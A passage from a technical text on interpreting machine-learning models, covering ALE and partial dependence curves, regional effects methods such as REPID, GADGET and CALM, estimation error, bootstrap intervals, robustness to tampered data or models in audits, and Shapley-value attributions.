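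| Method | x1 + x2: main effect of x1 | x1 + x2: interaction | x1·x2: main effect of x1 | x1·x2: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | x1 | 0 | 0 | x1·x2 |
| ALE | x1 | 0 | 0.40·x1² | x1·x2 − 0.40(x1² + x2²) |
| Hooker | x1 | 0 | 0.49·x1² | x1·x2 − 0.49(x1² + x2²) |
| Conditional averages | 1.8·x1 | −0.8(x1 + x2) | 0.80·x1² | x1·x2 − 0.80(x1² + x2²) |

ALE and Hooker's method both move part of the product into the main effects when the inputs are correlated, and Hooker's moves slightly more. Grömping's complaint that ALE main effects absorb part of an interaction therefore applies to Hooker's decomposition too.

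Apley and Zhu's practical objections to Hooker's method are stronger. The method requires an estimate of the joint density of all the inputs, which is difficult with many inputs, and it has to compute all the pieces of the decomposition together. ALE can compute one surface at a time by subtracting, averaging and adding. Ferrere and colleagues have since made Hooker's decomposition easier to compute. They build each piece from products of polynomials divided by the density of the inputs involved, then find the coefficients by least squares. If they stop at pairs of inputs, they need densities for only one or two inputs at a time, and the model's predictions only for the recorded cases.

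On an eight-input version of the bike data, their main effects and pair interactions reproduced 92% of the variance in a boosted-tree model's predictions and 91% in a neural network's. The remainder includes both interactions of three or more inputs and approximation error. Their theory also assumes that every combination of values within the inputs' ranges has a density above some positive minimum. Strongly correlated inputs such as height and weight come close to violating this, and dividing by a density near zero can make the estimates unstable. ALE needs no density estimates, but its grid for these two inputs would have empty cells where the density is near zero.

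## Splitting the data where effects differ

When an input pushes some predictions up and others down, an analyst can split the cases into groups and draw a separate curve, called a regional effect, for each group. Each curve is still an average, but if the groups are well chosen, it is close to the effect in every case it covers.

The simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, in which a third input reverses the slope of x2, is a simple example. Without the noise, their function is

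f = 0.2x1 − 5x2 + 10x2·1[x3 ≥ 0]

where 1[x3 ≥ 0] is 1 if x3 is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1.

| Cases | Share of the data | Average slope in x2 | Variance of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0 | 25 |
| x3 below 0 | 50% | −5 | 0 |
| x3 at least 0 | 50% | +5 | 0 |

The average slope of 0 is wrong for every case, but after a split at x3 = 0, each group's average is right for all its members. Here the formula shows where to split. With a fitted model, the analyst has to find the split point from the predictions, which requires a measure of how much the effects differ within a group.

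### Two measures of heterogeneity

Heterogeneity is the spread of individual effects around their average. One way to measure it is to subtract each ICE curve's average height from that curve, then take the mean squared distance between the centred curves and their average. In the example, the centred curves for x2 are the lines −5x2 and 5x2, and their average is a flat line at zero. The squared distance is 25x2², which averages 8.3 over the range of x2. After the split, the distance is zero in both groups.

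The second measure uses local effects, as ALE does. At each value z of the input, it takes the variance of the local effects among cases near z:

σ²(z) = E[(∂f/∂xj − μ(z))² | Xj = z]

Here μ(z) is the average local effect, which is also the slope of the ALE curve at z. For x2, this variance is 25 at every z.

RHALE, the version of ALE that sets bin widths automatically, displays this spread in two panels. The upper panel shows the ALE curve inside a shaded band, and the lower one shows the average slope in each bin with a violin plot, which is widest at the most common slopes. For x2 the curve is flat, but the band's edges are the lines −5x2 and 5x2, and the violin plot bulges at −5 and 5. Slopes spread evenly between −8.7 and 8.7 would give the same band, so a reader needs the violin plot to see that there are two groups.

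Gkolemis and colleagues drew the same display for x3, found no spread, and took this to confirm that x3 is unrelated to the output. They count the term containing x3 as part of the effect of x2. But if a case has x2 = 0.5, moving x3 from just below 0 to just above it raises the prediction by 5. The derivative with respect to x3 is zero on both sides of this jump, so a measure based on derivatives does not detect it. A finite difference across the jump is 10x2, which averages zero over the cases but has a variance of 33. Goldstein and colleagues had already found this spread in their boosted trees by plotting the standard deviation of the slopes of the ICE curves for x3, and it was concentrated between x3 = −0.025 and x3 = 0.025.

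### Heterogeneity from extrapolation

Herbinger (2023), in *On Grouping and Partitioning Approaches in Interpretable Machine Learning*, writes that heterogeneity usually comes from interactions or from extrapolation into regions with little or no data. Measures based on ICE curves mix the two, because each curve shows predictions for one case at input values that may be unrealistic for it.

Gkolemis and colleagues constructed an example in which x3 is almost equal to x1, and x1 is negative in five sixths of the cases:

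f = sin(2πx1)·(1[x1 < 0] − 2·1[x3 < 0]) + x1·x2 + x2

When x1 is positive, x3 is almost always positive too, so the sine term is zero and the slope of x1 is x2. But ICE curves hold x3 fixed as x1 varies, so for cases with negative x3, the sine term dips to −2 at x1 = 0.25, a pattern that hardly any real case follows. The spread of ICE curves therefore reflects both the interaction between x1 and x2, which matters for these data, and one between x1 and x3, which matters only for unrealistic cases. The spread of local effects among cases near each value of x1 includes almost none of the interaction between x1 and x3.

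### Searching for a split

REPID (regional effect plots with implicit interaction detection) looks for groups of observations whose ICE curves for one input differ little. The procedure has four steps.

1. Compute every case's ICE curve at a set of grid values, such as 20, and centre each curve on its own average.
2. At each grid value, square the distance between each centred curve and the average curve. The sum of these squares over all cases and grid values is the loss.
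3. For every other input and every possible threshold, divide the cases into two groups and add up their losses, measuring each group around its own average curve. Keep the split with the smallest total.
4. Repeat the search within each group until a stopping rule applies.

An ordinary decision tree grows the same way, but it reduces the spread of outcomes rather than of curves. In Goldstein and colleagues' example, the loss for x2 is 8.3 per case and grid value before any split. Splitting on x1 leaves the loss at 8.3, splitting at x3 = 0.5 reduces it to 5.6, and splitting at x3 = 0 reduces it to zero.

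*REPID* tests the method on a similar function in which the slope of x2 is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on x1 and x3. The fitted model was a random forest trained on 500 cases. The first split, on x3, removed 83.5% of the loss. Both groups then split on x1, which removed another 14%, for a total of 97.5% with four regional curves. In the true formula, x3 accounts for 80% of the variance in slopes and x1 for 20%, so the method ranked the two inputs correctly and roughly recovered their shares.

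An analyst can limit the depth of the tree or require a minimum number of cases in each group. The analyst can also allow a split only if it removes at least a fraction γ of the loss removed by the split above it. With γ = 0.15, a value that *REPID* uses in other experiments, each second-level split in this example would have had to remove 12.5% of the original loss. The two splits on x1 removed 7.4% and 6.6%, so the search would have stopped at two groups and averaged slopes of 8 and 16 together.

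### Several inputs and other curves

REPID finds separate regions for each input, so an analyst who studies ten inputs may get ten different divisions of the data. It also relies on ICE curves, so it extrapolates as they do. Herbinger and colleagues addressed both problems with GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects). The analyst chooses the inputs to explain and the inputs on which the data may split. GADGET then searches for one set of regions that reduces the total loss across all the inputs to explain.

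GADGET works with any kind of local effect that satisfies a condition called local decomposability. The effect of input xj in a given case must have the form

gj(xj) + terms that involve both xj and other inputs

The first part is the same for every case with the same xj, so subtracting the group's average removes it. The loss then measures only interactions with xj.

Uncentred ICE curves do not satisfy the condition. In Goldstein and colleagues' function, these curves include the term 0.2x1, which changes a curve's height but not its shape. If that term were 10x1, splitting at x1 = 0 would reduce the spread of the uncentred curves by 25, while the correct split on x3 would reduce it by 8.3. The search would therefore split on x1, even though x1 does not interact with any other input. Centring the curves removes the term, and so does taking the derivative with respect to x2. Herbinger and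 colleagues prove that centred ICE curves and the derivatives behind ALE both satisfy the condition, as do Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs.

They also prove that if the analyst allows splits on every input that interacts with the inputs being explained, enough splits will remove all the heterogeneity. Within each region, the joint effect of the inputs being explained is a sum of curves, one per input. The number of splits needed depends on the interaction. One split is enough for the jump in Goldstein and colleagues' example. For f = x1·x2 with x2 spread evenly between −1 and 1, two regions remove 75% of the heterogeneity in x1 and four remove 94%, but no finite number removes all of it.

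### How well GADGET finds the right regions

Herbinger and colleagues tested how correlation affects GADGET, using a function whose slope in x1 is 3 if x3 is positive and −3 otherwise. They drew 1,000 cases, fitted a model and ran GADGET, and repeated this 30 times at each of four correlations between x1 and x3. Up to a correlation of 0.7, GADGET always split on x3, whichever curves it used. At 0.9, with a neural network, it chose x3 for the first split in all 30 runs when using ALE but in 70% when using PD. With a model of the correct form, it chose x3 first in 97% of the runs when using PD.

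Extrapolation explains this difference. The networks predicted well on new data, with a mean squared error of 0.104, close to the minimum of 0.09 that the noise allows. They were unreliable only for combinations of x1 and x3 that rarely occur, and ICE curves include those combinations.

A second test used five regions in which x1 has slopes of 1, 4, −1, −3 and −5. Separating them requires a split on x3, then splits on x4 and x5, and finally one on x2. With boosted trees, GADGET always split on x3 first and went on to the second level in 90% of the runs with PD and 93% with ALE. It was less reliable with a random forest, where it found the second-level splits in 63% and 73% of the runs with PD. With ALE, it instead split too much, producing a median of seven regions for the boosted trees and nine for the forest when five would have been enough.

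Herbinger and colleagues fitted a random forest with ten inputs to the bicycle rental data and used GADGET with ALE to explain the effects of two of them, hour of the day and working day. A single split on working day removed 88% of the heterogeneity in these two effects. On days off, predicted rentals peak around the middle of the day instead of at rush hour, which the overall ALE curve does not show. Zhu and Apley found the same interaction with a different method and a neural network, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the forest or the splitting procedure.

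An application to criminal justice is closer to the lender's problem. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model on risk categories from COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts reoffending, for 3,373 black and white defendants. On average, predicted risk was only slightly higher for black defendants. GADGET split the data by age and number of earlier crimes into four regions and removed 86% of the heterogeneity. The differences by ethnicity were larger among people over 32 with many earlier crimes and people under 32 with few. A regulator who looked only at the average would have underestimated the differences in these groups. However, the result describes the researchers' own model, because they had no access to the commercial one.

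### Where the search can fail

GADGET and REPID choose the best single split at each step, so they can miss interactions that only a combination of splits would reveal. Take the three-way product f = x1·x2·x3 again, and let x2 and x3 each be −1 or 1 independently with equal probability. The slope of x1 is then +1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half, and splitting on x2 or x3 alone leaves the same mixture in both groups. Splitting on both would remove all the heterogeneity, but neither split reduces it alone, so the search has no basis for making a first split. The analyst would still see that the effect of x1 has large, unexplained heterogeneity, which the flat ALE curves and pair surfaces do not show.

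Correlated inputs create another difficulty because splitting on either one can produce similar regions. Suppose that in Goldstein and colleagues' example a fourth input, which the model ignores, has the same sign as x3 in 95% of cases. Splitting on it at zero would remove 81% of the heterogeneity in the effect of x2. The search would prefer x3, but if the analyst had not allowed splits on x3, the fourth input would look like the cause. When two inputs are nearly equivalent, small errors in the fitted model can also determine which one the search selects.

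Herbinger and colleagues observed this with a function in which x1 interacts with x2, and x3 is a noisy copy of x2. When they allowed splits on every input, GADGET also split on x3 and sometimes on a fourth input that had no effect on the outcome. To prevent this, they proposed a filter called PINT (permutation-based interaction detection). It shuffles the outcomes among the cases so that they are unrelated to the inputs, refits the model and records each input's heterogeneity. After 100 or more repetitions, PINT keeps an input only if its heterogeneity in the original model exceeds 95% of the values from the shuffled data. With PINT, GADGET considered only x1 and x2 and removed nearly as much heterogeneity with slightly fewer regions.

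PINT needs the training data and the learning algorithm, which a regulator may not have. It can also discard useful inputs. In the bicycle model it kept only hour and working day. When Herbinger and colleagues added temperature, GADGET used it to split the working days and reduced the heterogeneity of the hour's effect by a further 15%. An audit should also report the spurious interactions that PINT tries to filter out.

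Splitting the data into too many regions makes the explanation hard to interpret. Herbinger and colleagues recommend a maximum depth between 3 and 6, but a tree of depth 6 can have 64 regions, each with its own curve for every input. For a smooth interaction between two inputs, a single ALE surface would be easier to read. Stopping early keeps the number of regions small but leaves some effects mixed together. For a model of survival on the Titanic, *REPID* removed 64% of the heterogeneity in the effect of age, leaving 36% within the regions. Anyone who presents regional curves should report this remainder, because readers could otherwise think the regions account for more of the heterogeneity than they do.

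### Building the splits into the model

Gkolemis, Kavouras and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, use regional effects to construct a model that people can read directly. Their conditionally additive local model, or CALM, has the form

f(x) = c + Σ fj^(r)(xj)

where r is the region that the other inputs place the case in. Each input has its own small tree of regions, by default with at most two levels and therefore at most four curves. For Goldstein and colleagues' function, x2 would have two curves, and the sign of x3 would determine which one applies.

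To find its regions, CALM first trains boosted trees on the data. It then grows a separate tree for each input, choosing splits that reduce the heterogeneity of that input's ICE curves. It keeps only those input trees that bring its predictions closer to those of the boosted trees, then fits its own curves to the data without using the boosted trees. Because ICE curves extrapolate, strongly correlated inputs could lead to poor choices of region here too, although the method can also measure heterogeneity with ALE.

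In CALM's bicycle rental example, the hour 8 am contributes +246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and −122 on a day off. Moving from 8 am to 10 am lowers the prediction by 353 on every working day and raises it by 134 on every day off. Changes that cross 6:30 are harder to read, because the curves for temperature and year depend on whether the hour is before or after that time. Crossing it adds a jump of between 36 and 334 rentals that the hour's own curve does not include. CALM's plots mark such points with a dotted line. The same problem arises with x3 in RHALE's display, because an input can affect predictions by switching another input's curve.

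Gkolemis and colleagues compared CALM with additive models and with models that add surfaces for selected pairs of inputs. They used 24 public data sets and counted a difference only if it exceeded the variation between repeated fits.

| CALM compared with | 14 regression data sets | 10 classification data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | better on 8, level on 6 | better on 3, level on 7 |
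| Additive model with pairs | better on 1, level on 5, worse on 8 | level on 7, worse on 3 |

CALM was never worse than the additive model. Where boosted trees were more accurate than the additive model, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. It added about eight curves to the additive model, whereas the model with pairs added about 15 surfaces. Allowing three levels of splits instead of two raised the share closed in regression to 49%, but roughly doubled the number of interactions a reader has to follow.

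CALM outperforms a model with pairwise interactions most clearly when three inputs interact through thresholds. On a simulated function of this kind, CALM explained 99% of the variation in the outcome, compared with 71% for the pairwise model. On a smooth interaction between two inputs, the pairwise model did slightly better, explaining 97% compared with CALM's 96%.

The regions were fairly stable. Gkolemis and colleagues refitted CALM on five overlapping parts of each data set, and for 71% of the 376 inputs, the conditioning inputs were the same in all five fits. This figure includes inputs that CALM never split, so agreement was probably lower among the inputs it did split.

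They also asked 25 people how predicted rentals change with the hour, using CALM's separate curves for each region and the plots of a model with pairwise interactions. Participants answered only 54% of the questions correctly with CALM and 34% with the other model. The study did not balance the order in which people saw the two models, so practice may account for some of the difference.

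## Checking the estimate for error and manipulation

An analyst can choose the right average for a question and still draw a wrong curve. The fitted model may misrepresent the true relationship, or there may be too few cases to estimate the average well. Someone who wants a particular answer can also make the curve misleading by selecting the cases or altering the model.

### Four sources of error

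Heiß and colleagues compare an estimated curve with the true one, which is the curve the same method would give for the true relationship with unlimited data. Suppose an analyst repeatedly drew new data, refitted the model and redrew the curve. At any one value of the input, the average squared error would be

(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

Model bias is a systematic error in the fitted models, such as a tendency to flatten steep rises. Estimation bias is a systematic error in computing the curve from a given model, for example because some ALE bins are empty. Model variance comes from differences between models fitted to different training sets. Estimation variance comes from the choice of cases to average over, and would remain even if the model were fixed.

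A scientist has to consider all four terms, but a regulator who audits one lender's model needs to consider only the two estimation terms, because a curve that shows the model's mistakes is correct for the audit.

For PD, the estimation variance at a value v is the variance of the individual predictions at v, divided by the number of cases n. Once the curves are centred, only the spread of the centred ICE curves contributes, and that spread comes entirely from interactions. For ALE, the variances of the bin averages add up along the curve, so the estimation variance depends on the number of cases in each bin. Without interactions, these variances are also zero, because every case in a bin gives the same difference in prediction. The relevant interactions are those in the fitted model, even if the true relationship has none.

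ALE is especially sensitive to small samples when a model's predictions change in jumps. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent standard normal inputs, and 250 cases are divided into 100 bins, so each bin holds two or three. The table gives the standard error of the estimated change for a smooth interaction and for a jump.

| Model | Change to estimate | PD | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | from x1 = 0 to x1 = 1 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
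| x2 if x1 is above 0, otherwise 0 | the jump at x1 = 0 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

PD uses all 250 cases to estimate both the smooth change and the jump. ALE averages over about 85 cases for the smooth change, which extends over 34 bins, but it estimates the jump from only the few cases in the single bin that contains it. This matters for boosted trees because their predictions change only in jumps.

### PD and ALE in simulations

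Heiß and colleagues measured these errors in three settings where they knew the true function. In one, the function was x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2 and the two inputs had a correlation of 0.9. The other two settings had independent inputs; one used a standard test function of Friedman's, and the other used a physics formula for the interference of two waves. They fitted boosted trees and a smooth additive model with added pair interactions. They tuned one version of each model for accuracy and made another overfit, so that it learned noise in the training data. They used 1,250 or 10,000 cases and repeated everything 30 times.

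They computed each curve on the training data, on a held-out fifth of the cases, and by cross-validation. The table gives the mean squared error for x1 at correlation 0.9, using the tuned models. Each method's error is measured against its own true curve, so the comparison doesn't depend on which average suits the question better.

| Tuned model | Cases | Data for the curve | PD | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
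| Boosted trees | 1,250 | Training | 0.281 | 0.016 |
| Boosted trees | 1,250 | Held out | 0.301 | 0.047 |
| Boosted trees | 1,250 | Cross-validation | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| Boosted trees | 10,000 | Held out | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Additive with pairs | 1,250 | Training | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Additive with pairs | 1,250 | Held out | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Additive with pairs | 1,250 | Cross-validation | 0.005 | 0.010 |

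For the boosted trees, PD's typical error is about 0.55, which is large for a true curve with a standard deviation of 1. Bias accounts for 96% of the squared error on held-out data, and eight times as many cases remove less than half of it. The smooth model has almost no such error, so it probably comes from how trees extrapolate. But PD can also go wrong with a smooth formula. With 10,000 cases, the overfitted additive model has a held-out error of 0.225 for PD and 0.002 for ALE.

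ALE did much worse with overfitted boosted trees and few cases. The variance of its curve for x1 was 0.101 on the training data and 0.528 on the 250 held-out cases, where each of the 100 or so bins had only two or three cases. Estimation variance made up 0.492 of the 0.528. The variance of the PD curve on the same cases was 0.086, with only 0.002 from estimation. Adding the squared bias gives a total error of about 0.54 for ALE and 0.19 for PD, so here PD was closer to its own true curve despite extrapolating.

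When the inputs are independent, PD and ALE have the same true curve, so ALE's extra variance brings no benefit. On Friedman's function, with tuned boosted trees and 250 held-out cases, the error for x1 was 0.042 with PD and 0.141 with ALE. The input x4 has no interactions in that function, yet its ALE curve had an estimation variance of 3.84 with overfitted trees, which suggests that the trees had fitted interactions that the function does not contain.

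These variance estimates are rough. In the wave setting, one estimate of the estimation variance was 2.36, but the total variance, which includes it, was only 1.91. Heiß and colleagues attribute such results to unstable bin assignments. They also tested only two kinds of model, with at most seven inputs.

### Training data or held-out data

Some analysts prefer to draw the curve from held-out cases because the model may have overfitted the training data, while others prefer the training data because it is the larger sample. Reusing the training data could in theory add bias, but in the simulations the extra bias was negligible even for overfitted models. When cases were scarce, ALE's bias was often lower on the training data, probably because fewer bins were empty. An analyst with a small data set should therefore not discard the four fifths used for training just to draw the curve on unseen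 cases.

Cross-validation is a compromise that fits five models, each on four fifths of the cases, draws each model's curve on the remaining fifth and averages the five curves. For the overfitted trees at correlation 0.9, this reduced the variance of PD from 0.086 on held-out data to 0.051. But the averaged curve may not describe any one of the models, so it suits a scientist studying the relationship better than a regulator auditing the model a lender uses. A regulator with only a few hundred new cases would do better to use fewer bins.

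### What bootstrap intervals cover

The bootstrap estimates how much a curve would vary from sample to sample. The analyst draws many new samples of the original size from the data, with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all, and computes a curve for each sample. At each point, a 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the curves' heights. Okoli uses the full data set's bin edges for every sample, because curves with different edges could not be combined.

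A "data-only" bootstrap keeps the fitted model fixed, so its intervals reflect only estimation variance. A "model" bootstrap refits the model to each sample, so its intervals also include model variance. Okoli recommends this slower version when a data set is too small to split, and regards most data sets with fewer than 2,000 rows as small.

His two examples show how much the choice can matter. For diamond prices, he trained a neural network on 31,758 diamonds and computed ALE on 7,981 others. A data-only bootstrap with 100 samples gave nearly the same curves as a single calculation. For average mathematics scores in 160 schools, he fitted an additive model to all the data. The data-only intervals were mostly narrow, but refitting the model generally made them much wider, and the apparent difference between public and Catholic schools was no longer clear.

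If a model has no interactions, its ALE curve has no estimation variance, so a data-only bootstrap produces narrow intervals even if the model is badly wrong. The narrow intervals for the schools are therefore not evidence of a good fit.

Okoli also added a column of random numbers to each data set. In the diamond model, the ALE curve for this column sloped downwards. The slope indicates that the network had learned to use noise, so an auditor should not dismiss it as an error in ALE. Only refitting the network to other data could show whether the slope arose by chance during training.

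Neither kind of interval accounts for bias. In the simulation with tuned boosted trees and 1,250 cases, the held-out PD curve for x1 had a standard deviation of about 0.11 across refits, so a 95% interval would extend about 0.22 either side of the estimate. The typical bias was 0.54. A narrow interval around a flat curve also does not rule out opposite effects cancelling, because their average can be estimated precisely with enough cases.

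Software packages also differ in the intervals they draw. According to Okoli, the original ALEPlot package draws none, while the Python package ALEPython by default computes them from samples a tenth the size of the data set. Such intervals would be about three times as wide as those from samples the size of the full data set.

### A2D2E

A different estimator might reduce the variance without more data. *Accelerated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (Chang and Chang, 2025) proposes one called A2D2E, which calculates each slope from the corners of a small box around the case. The name refers to D-optimal design, which chooses measurement points to make estimated slopes as precise as possible. In a later version of the paper, Chang and Chang prove that the A2D2E curve approaches the ALE curve as the bins and boxes shrink, provided f is smooth.

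Their argument for lower variance assumes that every prediction contains independent noise with variance σ². In a bin with m cases, the variance of the estimated change is then

- 2σ²/m for ALE
- (w/δ)²·σ²/(m·2^(p−2)) for A2D2E

where w is the width of the bin, δ the width of the box and p the number of inputs. If the box is half as wide as the bin, A2D2E has twice ALE's variance with two inputs, the same variance with three, and half with four. The advantage therefore depends on having enough inputs or large enough boxes. The assumption is also doubtful, because a smooth model tends to make nearly the same error at neighbouring corners.

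In tests with neural networks, A2D2E was only slightly better than ALE. The clearest test used the additive function x1² + x2, for which all the methods estimate the same true curve.

| Dependence between inputs | PD | ALE | A2D2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.055 | 0.062 | 0.058 |
| Moderate | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.069 |
| Strong | 0.762 | 0.248 | 0.244 |

These errors are averages over 50 repetitions. The difference between ALE and A2D2E is larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.001 at moderate dependence, but far smaller than the uncertainty of 0.031 at strong dependence. Both methods had much lower errors than PD when the inputs were dependent.

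A2D2E can reuse the same corner predictions for every input, which limits the computation it needs. Computing all the curves for an eight-input model with 500 cases took 0.65 seconds with A2D2E and 0.22 seconds with ALE. A2D2E improves on ALE too little to substitute for more cases or a better model.

### Tampering with the data

A curve depends on both the model and the data, so someone can change it by changing only the data. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts 1 if x1 and x2 have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The partial dependence (PD) is the share of cases with positive x2 when x1 is positive, and the share with negative x2 when x1 is negative. If both shares are half, the curve is flat at 0.5. If someone supplies a sample in which 80% of cases have positive x2, the curve jumps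 from 0.2 to 0.8 at x1 = 0.

This works only because the inputs interact. In an additive model, changing the other inputs moves the PD curve up or down but does not change its shape.

Baniecki and colleagues prove that if no prediction is larger than B in absolute value, such changes can move the PD curve by at most 2B times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For a model that predicts probabilities, subtracting 0.5 from every prediction reduces B from 1 to 0.5 without affecting how far the curve moves, so a distance of 0.05 can move it by at most 0.05.

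The limit for ALE depends on the model's steepest slope, L. At a value x, the curve moves by at most

2L · (x − lowest value) · D

where D is the largest total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other inputs among cases with the same value of x1. The limit grows along the range because changes accumulate. It gives no guarantee for decision trees, whose jumps have no finite slope.

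Altering only a few cases can make D large. In the same-sign example with 40 bins, ALE estimates the whole jump from the cases in one bin. Someone could therefore create the same jump of 0.6 by changing x2 for some of the cases in that bin, which holds a fortieth of the data, and PD would hardly change.

Baniecki and colleagues tried to manipulate curves for neural networks trained on three data sets. They used random noise and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined data sets, favouring those that moved the curve furthest. In most cases they could drastically change the curves for a diabetes model, but they often struggled to move those for a synthetic data set. PD was more robust on average than the M plot. They did not test ALE in this experiment, so the theoretical limit is the only evidence for its resistance to tampered data.

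### Changing the model

Baniecki and colleagues show that if two models' predictions never differ by more than 0.01, their PD curves also differ by at most 0.01. But the predictions must be this close for every combination of inputs, including unrealistic ones. A lender could therefore flatten the PD curve for age without changing any real decision, by changing predictions only for applicants who could not exist, such as 20-year-olds with 40 years of employment. ALE largely avoids these combinations, so this trick would have little effect on it.

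A small change to a model's predictions can shift its ALE curve considerably if the change is steep. Baniecki and colleagues show that the ALE curves of two models differ by at most the largest difference between the models' slopes, multiplied by the distance along the input's range. This limit can be large even when the models make almost identical predictions, because their slopes can still be very different.

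Suppose a lender's predicted risk rises by 0.08 from the youngest applicants to the oldest, spread evenly over 40 bins, and an applicant's bin can be inferred from years since leaving school. The lender adds a term to the model that falls from +0.001 to −0.001 as age moves from the lower edge of the applicant's own bin to the upper edge, and stays level outside the bin. This lowers the average difference in every bin by 0.002, or 0.08 over 40 bins, so the ALE curve becomes flat even though no prediction has changed by more than 0.001. The PD curve would still show almost the whole rise. An ALE curve with ten bins would still show most of it, because the term could then lower the curve by at most 0.02.

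The later version of Chang and Chang's paper contains a similar result for A2D2E that does not require slopes. The curve can move by at most an amount proportional to the largest difference in predictions divided by the width of the box. Very small boxes therefore make the curve more sensitive to tiny changes in the model.

In practice, ALE can also be too insensitive. Baniecki and colleagues added random noise to the weights of neural networks trained on six data sets, starting with the last layer and working backwards, and repeated the test 20 times. In many cases the ALE curves, computed with DALE, changed much less than PD and the M plot, even when the noise made the networks less accurate. They count this as failing the test because they think an explanation should change when its model does. But the average slopes may really have changed less than the predictions. Either way, an unchanged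 ALE curve is weak evidence that a lender has not changed its model.

### Checks in order

Someone auditing a single model needs the first five checks. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the world should also do the last three.

1. Draw the curve on cases that the model's owner did not select. A different shape suggests that the original sample was unrepresentative or that someone tampered with it.
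2. Count the cases in each bin and redraw the ALE curve with half and a quarter as many bins. Bumps that disappear usually come from having too few cases, though they may also be real effects narrower than the new bins. A long rise that appears only with fewer bins suggests that small, steep terms were hiding it.
3. Bootstrap the data with the model fixed. A wide interval means that the cases are too few to average over the model's interactions.
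4. Compare PD with ALE. If they disagree, look at the marked ICE curves: bends far from the marks point to extrapolation, and differences in shape near them to interactions.
5. Plot the spread of the local effects. A flat curve with a wide spread is a sign of cancellation.
6. Compare the model's accuracy on training data and new cases. A large gap indicates overfitting, so the curve may change substantially with a different training set.
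7. Refit the model to bootstrap samples. If the curves change while accuracy stays about the same, the data do not determine the effect.
8. Fit a different kind of model that is equally accurate. If its curve differs by more than the refitting intervals allow, at least one of the models is biased.

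## Explaining one prediction with one number per input

A rejected loan applicant wants an explanation of one prediction, which a curve averaged over other applicants does not provide. The usual explanation is a list of attributions, numbers that give each input a share of the prediction. But two models can have the same attributions and still respond quite differently when an input changes.

### The Shapley value

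The best-known attribution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. To apply it to a model, an analyst treats the inputs as the team members and the prediction as the earnings. The analyst also needs a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The simplest value function sets every unknown input to a fixed baseline value, such as zero.

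The calculation reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. That change depends on which inputs came before, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. Two inputs have two orders, and the Shapley value of x1 is

φ1 = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

where v(1) is the output when only x1 is known. With d inputs, an exact calculation needs v for all 2^d sets of inputs. That is 1,024 sets for ten inputs and over a billion for thirty, so most software approximates the average.

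Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list the conditions, or axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the prediction minus v(none).
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference to every set of other inputs get the same attribution.
- Dummy: an input that never makes a difference gets zero.
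- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, so are its attributions.

### Three models with the same attributions

Suppose a lender's model uses two yes-or-no inputs, whether the applicant has a steady job (x1) and whether someone guarantees the loan (x2). Its score runs from 0 to 1, and the baseline is an applicant with neither. The table shows three possible models and their attributions for an applicant who has both.

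| Model | Score with neither | Score with one | Score with both | Shapley values | Leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: both required | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| OR: either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Additive: ½x1 + ½x2 | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

In the AND model, whichever input comes second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each input gets 1 in one order and 0 in the other. In the OR model, whichever comes first gets 1. In the additive model, each input adds ½ in either order. Averaging over the two orders therefore gives (½, ½) for all three models. But if the guarantor withdraws, the applicant's score falls to 0 under AND, stays at 1 under OR and falls to ½ under the additive model.

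The reason is easier to see if the formula is rearranged as

φ1 = [v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)]

The second bracket is the four-corner difference that measures an interaction. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the additive model. The Shapley value adds half of it to the effect of x1 alone, which gives 0 + ½, 1 − ½ and ½ + 0. All three totals are ½, so a reader who sees only the total cannot recover the two parts. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values cannot show whether inputs reinforce or duplicate each other, and that showing this requires scores for groups of inputs.

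A leave-one-out score is the drop in the prediction when one input returns to its baseline and the others stay as they are. The applicant can use these scores to see exactly what happens if the guarantor withdraws, and the scores differ between the three models. However, they add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, although the prediction is 1 in both cases. Someone who read the OR model's zeros as shares of the prediction would conclude that neither the job nor the guarantor mattered.

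### Integrated gradients

For neural networks, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which replaces the orders with a straight path from the baseline to the case. The attribution of an input is its total change along the path, multiplied by the average slope of f with respect to that input:

IGj = (xj − bj) ∫ ∂f/∂xj (b + t(x − b)) dt

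where b is the baseline and t runs from 0 to 1. The attributions again add up to f(x) − f(b). The method needs between 20 and 300 calls to the network, even for an image with thousands of inputs.

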